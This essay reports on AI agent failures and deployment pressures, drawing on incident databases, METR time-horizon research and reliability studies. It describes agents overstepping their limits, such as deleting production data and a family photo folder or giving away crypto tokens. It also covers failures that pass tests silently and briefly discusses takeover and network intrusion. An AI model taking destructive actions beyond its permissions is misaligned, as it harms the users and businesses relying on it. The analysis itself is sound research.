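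The difference between the rates of harm with and without a hazard is an estimate of how much harm the hazard causes. One OpenAI model, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (18%) and in one of 549 without it (0.2%), so the hazard accounts for almost all of the harm. Across five models from four companies, the rate was 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

The team reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilt cases. That figure includes 39 cases that it reproduced only by using older or weaker models or by changing the rebuilt case. These were among 51 cases in which none of the five models caused the harm during the main runs. Current models therefore seem to have stopped making some of the recorded mistakes.

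One failure that current models still repeat involves iCloud, Apple's online storage, which can move a document online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent reorganising folders copies the placeholders and deletes the originals. When the team tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on reconstructions of ten incidents, both made this mistake every time and none of the other nine.

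Differences between the rebuilt cases explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. This is the best evidence so far for the deployment view's claim that an agent's surroundings matter more than which model an organisation chooses. But the result applies to five models of roughly the same generation, so it doesn't show that a much more capable model would behave like them. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 cases it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the others.

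The team also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and let the same model choose again, changing one thing at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one change made the harm much less likely. In most of these, the original task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But in 42 sessions the agent saw the hazard and went ahead, and even a warning immediately beforehand made too little difference. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for 37 of the 42. So some of these failures come from the model, even when the setup gives it the information it needs.

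### What a count leaves out

None of the collections can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out. In ROGUE-AI, incidents without an attacker rose from about one a month in 2025 to almost eight a month in 2026. If agents did seven times as much work in 2026, the risk per task may not have changed, and if they did twenty times as much, it fell. McKinsey's figures on companies scaling agents don't settle this, because they count companies rather than tasks. OpenAI's scan of its coding agents had a denominator, but it covered only OpenAI's products.

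Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the registry's harm percentages can't establish that, because it counts incidents without a denominator. Actual harm appears in 8% of its records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 come from researchers disclosing or demonstrating weaknesses, and such records rarely involve harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents are observed attacks or failures, which usually involve harm.

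Reporting is selective too. Crane had lost his customers' bookings and needed Railway's help, so he had a strong reason to publish. A letting agency that had sent wrong notices to 50 tenants would have much less reason, unless a law required it to report the error. Companies that publish more about their own incidents also look worse. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, but those totals include incidents from the companies' own evaluations and probably reflect how many people use their products.

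The collections also overlap. The Replit deletion is in all three, so adding up 199, 487 and 695 would count it three times. Even so, each has large gaps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one of their two databases and 16 in the other, but only six were in both. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents in the two databases.

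Other failures never reach a database because nobody notices them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines silent failures, which the usual checks don't detect, and confirms 170 in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent systems. Unlike most records of agent failures, the paper includes the total number of runs, which gives a failure rate of about one in six. The runs came from security test sets, so the rate in everyday use may be quite different.

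Silent failures also occur in everyday use. A personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026 had 22 documented incidents over eight weeks, despite more than 4,000 automated tests. About 70% of the silent failures were caught by people looking at the assistant's output, rather than by tests or audits. Some incidents lasted up to 60 days.

### How bad the worst cases are

Most of the harm on record is modest compared with the disasters that either side fears. Of ROGUE-AI's 72 cases in the wild, 32 were data losses. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet gave away tokens worth about $441,000. Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while cleaning up a desktop. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, although Amazon blamed misconfigured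 access controls. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data for two hours and that an Instagram support chatbot let hackers take over thousands of accounts.

Whether AI agents have already killed people depends partly on what counts as an agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe some fatal incidents, but these involve other kinds of system. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while trying to visit a chatbot persona that had told him it was real. A Tesla driver who had routinely used Autopilot for months died on a trip in which his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes.

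It may also depend on a case that investigators have not settled. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If Maven's output did lead to the strike, this case would outweigh everything else in the collections, and it would be a failure of human checking as well as of software. Until the findings are public, it shouldn't count as an agent failure or as proof that AI played no part.

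The technology outages of November 2026 show the opposite risk, of blaming AI for harm it may not have caused. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The known connection to AI is indirect, as organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and these repairs can cause new faults. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage.

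The record supports the claim that careless deployment repeatedly causes real harm, but so far that harm has mostly been limited and often reversible. This is partly because of what people have chosen to connect agents to. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave it access to the company's whole Railway account, and the data it deleted were car rental bookings. If a hospital had kept patients' drug records under the same arrangement, people could have died during 30 hours without them, even if every record was later recovered.

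## How fast agents are improving, and whether that makes them reliable

Seven weeks before the PocketOS deletion, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the deletion, could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. So a model can be very capable and still delete the wrong thing. Rapid progress makes it more likely that superintelligence is close, but it makes careless deployment a passing problem only if agents also become dependable. Researchers have to measure dependability separately from capability.

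### How METR measures progress

The 12-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure devised by METR, the non-profit where Cotra works, which tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, mostly of software work. Agents attempt the same tasks, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

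*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the expert's time on the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*), and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the expert's time, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner, but it fails at half of such tasks.

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

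Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took eight hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

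At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so a forecaster could have the level badly wrong and still get the date nearly right, as long as the trend continues. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might affect the trend itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

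### Forecasts and mathematics

People have been predicting for years that AI progress would fade. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

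| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
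| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still missed the first two by a wide margin. He adds that people who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right, which fits the theory that AI spreads slowly through the economy.

Other forecasts held up better. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd says his early forecasts missed because nobody knew in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. His forecasts improved once he assumed it would. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. November's 27 hours, though measured on harder tasks,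 is close to her January guess. Extrapolating the recent trend has worked better than expecting it to fade, and perhaps also better than revising it upwards after each impressive model.

Almost nobody expected AI to improve at mathematics as fast as it has. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a result like the Navier–Stokes one a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between finding known answers and having new ideas.

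Given these results, it is hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. The results are weaker evidence about general judgement, because failed attempts do less harm in mathematics than in most work. Suppose an agent finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts and a program can check every attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is above 99%, and the wrong ones have only used computing time. A payroll agent can't work like this, because its first wrong payment goes out before anyone can discard it.

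### Research that no program can mark

Automatic checking also helps during training, because a developer can reward a model for every correct answer without paying a person to judge it. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. This matters for superintelligence because recursive self-improvement requires AI to choose research questions and recognise dead ends, as well as write code.

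*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the data given to a model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and processors for experiments. Because the original papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. On a scale of one to six, one agent's paper got a 2 and the other's got a 1, both clear rejections.

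The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents were poor at judging when a question was settled. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

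Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. The team repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, though, and a result from the summer can quickly go out of date.

Newer tests still find a gap. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an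 employee. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too. There is good evidence that a gap exists but weaker evidence that it is growing, since the agent-written papers have so far provided only one measurement.

### Faster research without independent researchers

Agents can speed up research without running whole projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

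METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

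The estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecaster who expected this soonest had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029.

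A doubling of speed is compatible with the rejected papers. Suppose a research project is 80% engineering and 20% judgement, which are invented proportions. If agents did the engineering instantly while people supplied the judgement at their old pace, the project would go five times as fast, and that would be the limit. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving a score that a program can measure, the limit would be much higher. The case for a takeoff in 2027 therefore depends on agents acquiring research judgement soon or on companies needing little of it.

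### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An agent can become better at research without becoming safer to leave in charge of a rent account unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from accuracy. For robustness, they divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that normally succeeds at 60% of tasks, and at 54% when its tools sometimes fail, scores 0.9. One that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, although it still gets more tasks right than the first agent.

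Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish two ways an agent's confidence can be useful, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still don't help the letting agency decide which notices to check. For that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They call this discrimination, and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

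They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set, called GAIA, had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. They then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and most models handled tool failures well. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination didn't noticeably improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding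 the wrong amount, which is similar to the letting agency's problem.

Two sets of tasks can't represent everything agents do, and grading the tasks is hard. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the strongest.

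In more recent research by OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. These success rates don't measure consistency, but they show that even OpenAI's own agents can be good at one job and poor at a related one, so a deployer needs results for the particular job it has in mind.

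*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 survey, adds that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Even a thousand minor errors may give little warning of one that deletes a database. The survey therefore recommends measuring both how often an agent fails and whether people can recover from its actions.

### What a 27-hour horizon means at 99%

A company wouldn't let an agent run its payroll if half the runs failed. The length of job that an agent can finish 99 times in 100 is more relevant, and under a simple assumption it follows from the 50% horizon. Suppose the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work. With a 27-hour horizon, its chance of completing a job that takes a person *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/27). Setting this to 0.99 gives

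*t* = 27 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.39 hours,

or about 23 minutes. For one failure in 1,000, the rate assumed for the letting agency, the job has to take a person little more than two minutes.

The 99% horizon would have to become 69 times longer to reach 27 hours. That takes just over six doublings, or about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, so it would happen around September 2028 if the trend held.

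Assuming a constant failure rate is probably too generous. In 2025 METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A constant rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than its record on long ones would suggest, perhaps because some tasks, however short, need a skill the model lacks. For a 27-hour horizon, the table compares a constant failure rate with METR's logistic formula, using the *β* that fits GPT-5's two figures (about 0.81).

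| Success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Months to reach 27 hours | Longest task on GPT-5's curve | Months to reach 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 | 4.9 hours | 9 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 | 6 minutes | 29 |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 34 | 20 seconds | 44 |

The lower rows are extrapolations and are hard to confirm by testing. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of the relevant kind without failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's enlarged collection from January had only 228 tasks of all lengths.

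Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Five minutes and 23 minutes are both within that range, so giving the agent a five-minute job instead of a 23-minute one might reduce the risk much less than the calculation implies.

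A constant failure rate could be too pessimistic for long jobs, because an agent that checks its work can recover from an early mistake. It could be too optimistic if agents drift from their instructions, as the research agents in the shadow evaluations did over several days, since a job with that problem gets riskier as it goes on.

Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he puts the benchmark-based horizon for September at 26.7 hours, while the central estimates for the companies' own work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap may arise because Naam derives the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, the best horizon that METR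 had measured at 80% success by April was about 15 times the OpenAI figure. Deployers should probably expect less from an agent than its test results suggest.

### Why safer agents can cause more harm

At one serious error in every 1,000 cases, the letting agency's agent made 50 a year. Suppose a new model cuts the rate to one in 4,000, and the agency now trusts it with deposits, repairs and the accounts of several smaller firms, raising the number of cases to 500,000 a year. The agent would then make 125 serious errors a year, 2.5 times as many as before, because the number of cases rose tenfold while the error rate fell fourfold.

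Each tenant is safer than before, and the agency gets far more work done, so this may still be worthwhile. But regulators and courts would have more complaints to handle. If each additional job also comes with broader permissions, the average error may do more damage too.

Whether this happens depends on how people use the improvement. If an agent is equally likely to fail at each moment of a job, doubling its horizon roughly halves the failures on short jobs of a fixed length. Doubling it every 3.6 months would cut those failures about tenfold in a year, and total failures would rise only if the number of jobs grew faster than that. But employers are likely to give agents longer jobs once agents can handle them. If job length grows in step with the horizon, the failure rate per job stays the same, and total failures grow in proportion to the number of jobs.

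The rise in recorded incidents during 2026 can't show which effect is stronger, because it could come from heavier use, more ambitious jobs or better reporting.

### What each view gains and loses

Fast progress mainly supports the first premise of the superintelligence view, that developers can build such a system, perhaps soon. Newport's strong form of the deployment view requires near-certainty that language models won't reach superintelligence, which is harder to defend after a year in which AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Fast progress supports the other four premises much less, because a longer time horizon isn't evidence about what goals training produces or who would win a conflict.

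Unreliability offers some protection against a takeover, because an agent that makes frequent mistakes will probably fail at a plan that requires months of faultless secret work. But it offers little protection when the agent can try again. An agent looking for a way into a network, like one looking for a proof, may need to succeed only once.

Supporters of the moderate form of the deployment view have good evidence that today's agents are not ready to do many jobs unsupervised, including some that take a person only a few minutes. They have less reason to assume that this will remain true. They could lose the argument about reliability within a few years, at least for routine work that a program can check, and would then have to rely more on the argument about total harm.

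But waiting for agents to become reliable is a poor plan on either view. If the trend lasts long enough for agents to complete 27-hour jobs 99% of the time, then by the same calculation they would complete jobs of about 1,860 hours, roughly a working year, half the time. An organisation that waits for its agents to become reliable should therefore expect them to be far more capable by then too.

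## What pushes companies to deploy agents early

Many large companies plan to deploy AI agents soon. In a poll of 900 chief executives in early 2026, 83% expected to have agents in full production that year, but only 31% were confident about deploying them at scale, down from 41% a year earlier. The figures come from *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) by Dataiku, which sells software for building and controlling agents. If both percentages cover everyone who answered, at least 52% expected to have agents in full production that year but weren't confident about deploying them at scale.

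Deploying an agent early can be a sensible choice for the company and the person running it, even though it looks reckless. The letting agency gained from an agent that cost its tenants more than it saved. The same can happen on a larger scale when the harm comes from rare disasters.

### How a bad bet can pay

Suppose a firm gains $2 million a year from an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $300 million loss. The expected loss is $6 million a year, but the firm would bear only 20% of it, or $1.2 million. Customers, suppliers and the public would bear the rest. The firm therefore expects to come out $800,000 ahead each year by deploying the agent, even though the total expected loss exceeds the gain by $4 million.

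If *G* is the yearly gain, *p* the yearly chance of the disaster, *L* the loss and *s* the share that the firm bears, the firm profits from deploying whenever

*G* > *s* × *p* × *L*,

but the deployment is worthwhile overall only if *G* > *p* × *L*. With these figures, the firm profits at any risk below 3.3% a year, and everyone together gains only if the risk is below 0.67%. An agent whose risk falls between those two numbers is a good investment for the firm and a bad one for everybody else.

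Now suppose the firm could have staff approve every large action, which would cost $1.2 million a year and cut the risk to 0.2%.

| Choice | Firm's yearly result if it bears 20% of the loss | Firm's yearly result if it bears all of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Don't deploy | $0 | $0 |
| Deploy without approvals | +$800,000 | −$4 million |
| Deploy with approvals | +$680,000 | +$200,000 |

The last column also shows the combined result for everyone. A firm that bears 20% of the loss saves $120,000 by skipping the approvals, while a firm that bears all of it pays for them and still deploys. So liability can make a deployment safer without preventing it. In this example, the firm's share only has to rise from 20% to just over 22% for approvals to become its better choice.

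Liability works less well on a firm that can't pay. A firm worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so even if a court could order it to pay the full $300 million, its expected loss is only $1 million and it skips the approvals. Compulsory insurance for the whole loss would lead it to use them, because an insurer would have to charge about $6 million a year without approvals and $600,000 with them. But the insurer would need a way to check that staff really read what they approve. Ordinary insurance for the firm's own 20% of the loss would cost about $1.2 million and wouldn't change its choice.

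Competition, however, pushes companies to deploy. If not using agents would also lose the firm $3 million a year in business to rivals that use them, deploying is worth $5 million a year to it. If approvals weren't practical, the firm would then deploy without them even if it bore 80% of the loss. For society as a whole, that extra $3 million is mostly a transfer from one company to another.

The example assumes that somebody knows the risk is 2%. A real firm would have to guess, because nobody has counted how many tasks agents carry out. Its own experience would help very little, because a firm with a 2% yearly risk has a 90% chance of going five years without the disaster.

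### Executives and boards

A chief executive who expects to stay for five years has the same 90% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong, but has to show results much sooner. So even a firm that bears all of its losses may be run by someone who does not bear them.

Most of the surveys about this pressure come from companies with something to sell. Dataiku paid the polling firm Harris for a series of them. Fortune (2025) covered a 2025 poll of 500 chief executives, Virtualization Review (2025) covered a poll of data executives, and Dataiku (2026) published a poll of chief information officers in February. BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, based *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) on its own survey.

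| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Pressure to move | Signs of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization Review, 2025 | More than 800 senior data executives | Dataiku | 73% said top management underestimates how hard it is to make AI reliable | 52% had delayed or blocked agents that they couldn't explain |
| Dataiku, February 2026 | 600 chief information officers | Dataiku | 74% said their role would be at risk | 85% said problems with tracing or explaining AI had delayed or stopped projects |
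| Dataiku, May 2026 | 900 chief executives | Dataiku | 80% said their job was at risk if AI fails | 51% had delayed AI projects because of uncertain regulation |
| BCG, May 2026 | 351 chief executives and 274 directors | BCG | About 60% of chief executives said their board was rushing | More than half of chief executives wanted boards to separate hype from reality |

Dataiku compares its 80% with 74% a year earlier, but the 2025 poll covered only Europe and the United States, while the later one added Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The press release also gives both 62% and 67% as the share of chief executives worldwide whose boards are pressing for results. Dataiku's product appeals both to executives who fear falling behind and to those who fear losing control, so the company has a reason to publicise both fears. BCG also found boards pressing, which makes the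 general picture more believable than the exact percentages.

BCG also found that chief executives may overestimate the pressure. They thought 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for the return on AI, but directors put it at 27%. One director wanted chief executives not to "apply pressure that incentivizes your team to make rash decisions". BCG suggests that directors who know less about AI want to move faster, but the evidence is weak because its chart covers only directors who were uncertain of their own knowledge, and there may have been as few as about five of them among the 274.

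Chief executives no longer worry only about falling behind. In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 65% worried more about investing too much than too little. But their main worry was committing to the wrong supplier, and an executive who chooses an agent carefully can still give it too many permissions.

### A company that ordered twice the output

Boards press chief executives to adopt AI, and the executives often pass the pressure on to their staff as a target. At Shopify, using AI effectively is "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and studies what happened after the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set such a target.

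In June 2025 he or she emailed the engineers to say that the company would use AI to double its productivity within twelve months, measured in pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

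The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company hit its target two months early. The announcement seems to have had little effect. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and then kept rising with further use.

To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide trend, which could include effects of AI that this method can't isolate. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with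 use.

The engineers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But bug fixes increased faster than new features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether some of the extra fixes were repairing code that AI had recently written.

Reviewing the code was harder to speed up. The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. AI reviewers made up for the shortage of human reviewers, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

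The number of changes that no human reviewed therefore rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large. But people still reviewed more code in total than before.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence that the target didn't lead to much more bad code. But that share only includes mistakes that somebody noticed, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Conditions at the company were also favourable, since it had unlimited access to commercial tools and encouraged its workforce to experiment. The study supports the claim that targets weaken human checking, but it doesn't show that harm followed.

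### More code than finished software

Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got anything more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

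Developers who used all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases (versions people can install). Four large app stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. A simplified version with one stage gives the idea. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort available at the next stage, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight, which is an invented assumption. Finished output is then

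*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort (an elasticity of 0.25). If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Their own model has several stages but shares this property, and it implies that a company would gain more from better reviewing than from more code.

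The study can't settle the question for every company because it leaves out most software that businesses write for their own use, including the kind of code that He and colleagues counted. Research centres at Wharton and in Chicago helped to fund it, and some of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. However, the results were not very favourable to Microsoft.

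The difference between the two numbers matters to a manager deciding how many people to keep. Someone who sees 180% more commits might conclude that 36 programmers can now do the work of 100. But if releases are the company's real product and rise by 30%, it still needs about 77. Cutting to 36 would also remove many of the people who review the agents' work.

*The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Ford. The company installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems that were supposed to replace veteran engineers. One of its vice-presidents later admitted that Ford had "mistakenly" expected AI and a set of design requirements to produce a high-quality product. Ford could correct the mistake because the engineers were still available to rehire. It brought veterans back to train the systems and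 younger staff, and has since returned to the top of the JD Power quality rankings.

### What investors reward

Investors pay for the growth they expect, so a slowdown can reduce an AI company's value by far more than the sales it loses. Suppose investors value a company at ten times the revenue they expect it to have in three years. If its revenue is $10 billion and doubles every year, it will reach $80 billion, so the company is worth $800 billion today. If customers become more careful and revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it will reach about $34 billion. The company is then worth about $340 billion, less than half as much, even if it keeps all its customers.

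This pressure is strongest just before a company goes public. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to do so in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies could end up releasing models on different timetables. However, the evidence linking public offerings to haste is circumstantial, and a serious accident just before an offering would also put investors off.

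Companies that need investors' money also have a reason to exaggerate what their AI can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors brought fraud charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. They alleged he told investors that AI was completing customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

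In these cases, the AI was largely missing. Proving that a company had exaggerated the reliability of an agent that does exist would be harder, because an accurate success rate on one kind of task can be badly misleading about another.

### What vendors sell

A vendor that charges by use earns money whether or not its customer benefits. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but only to about $20 in April. That is probably cheap compared with an engineer's time, so the company may still have been getting a good deal. But a target that counts pull requests gives engineers a reason to use more AI even where the extra code isn't worth much.

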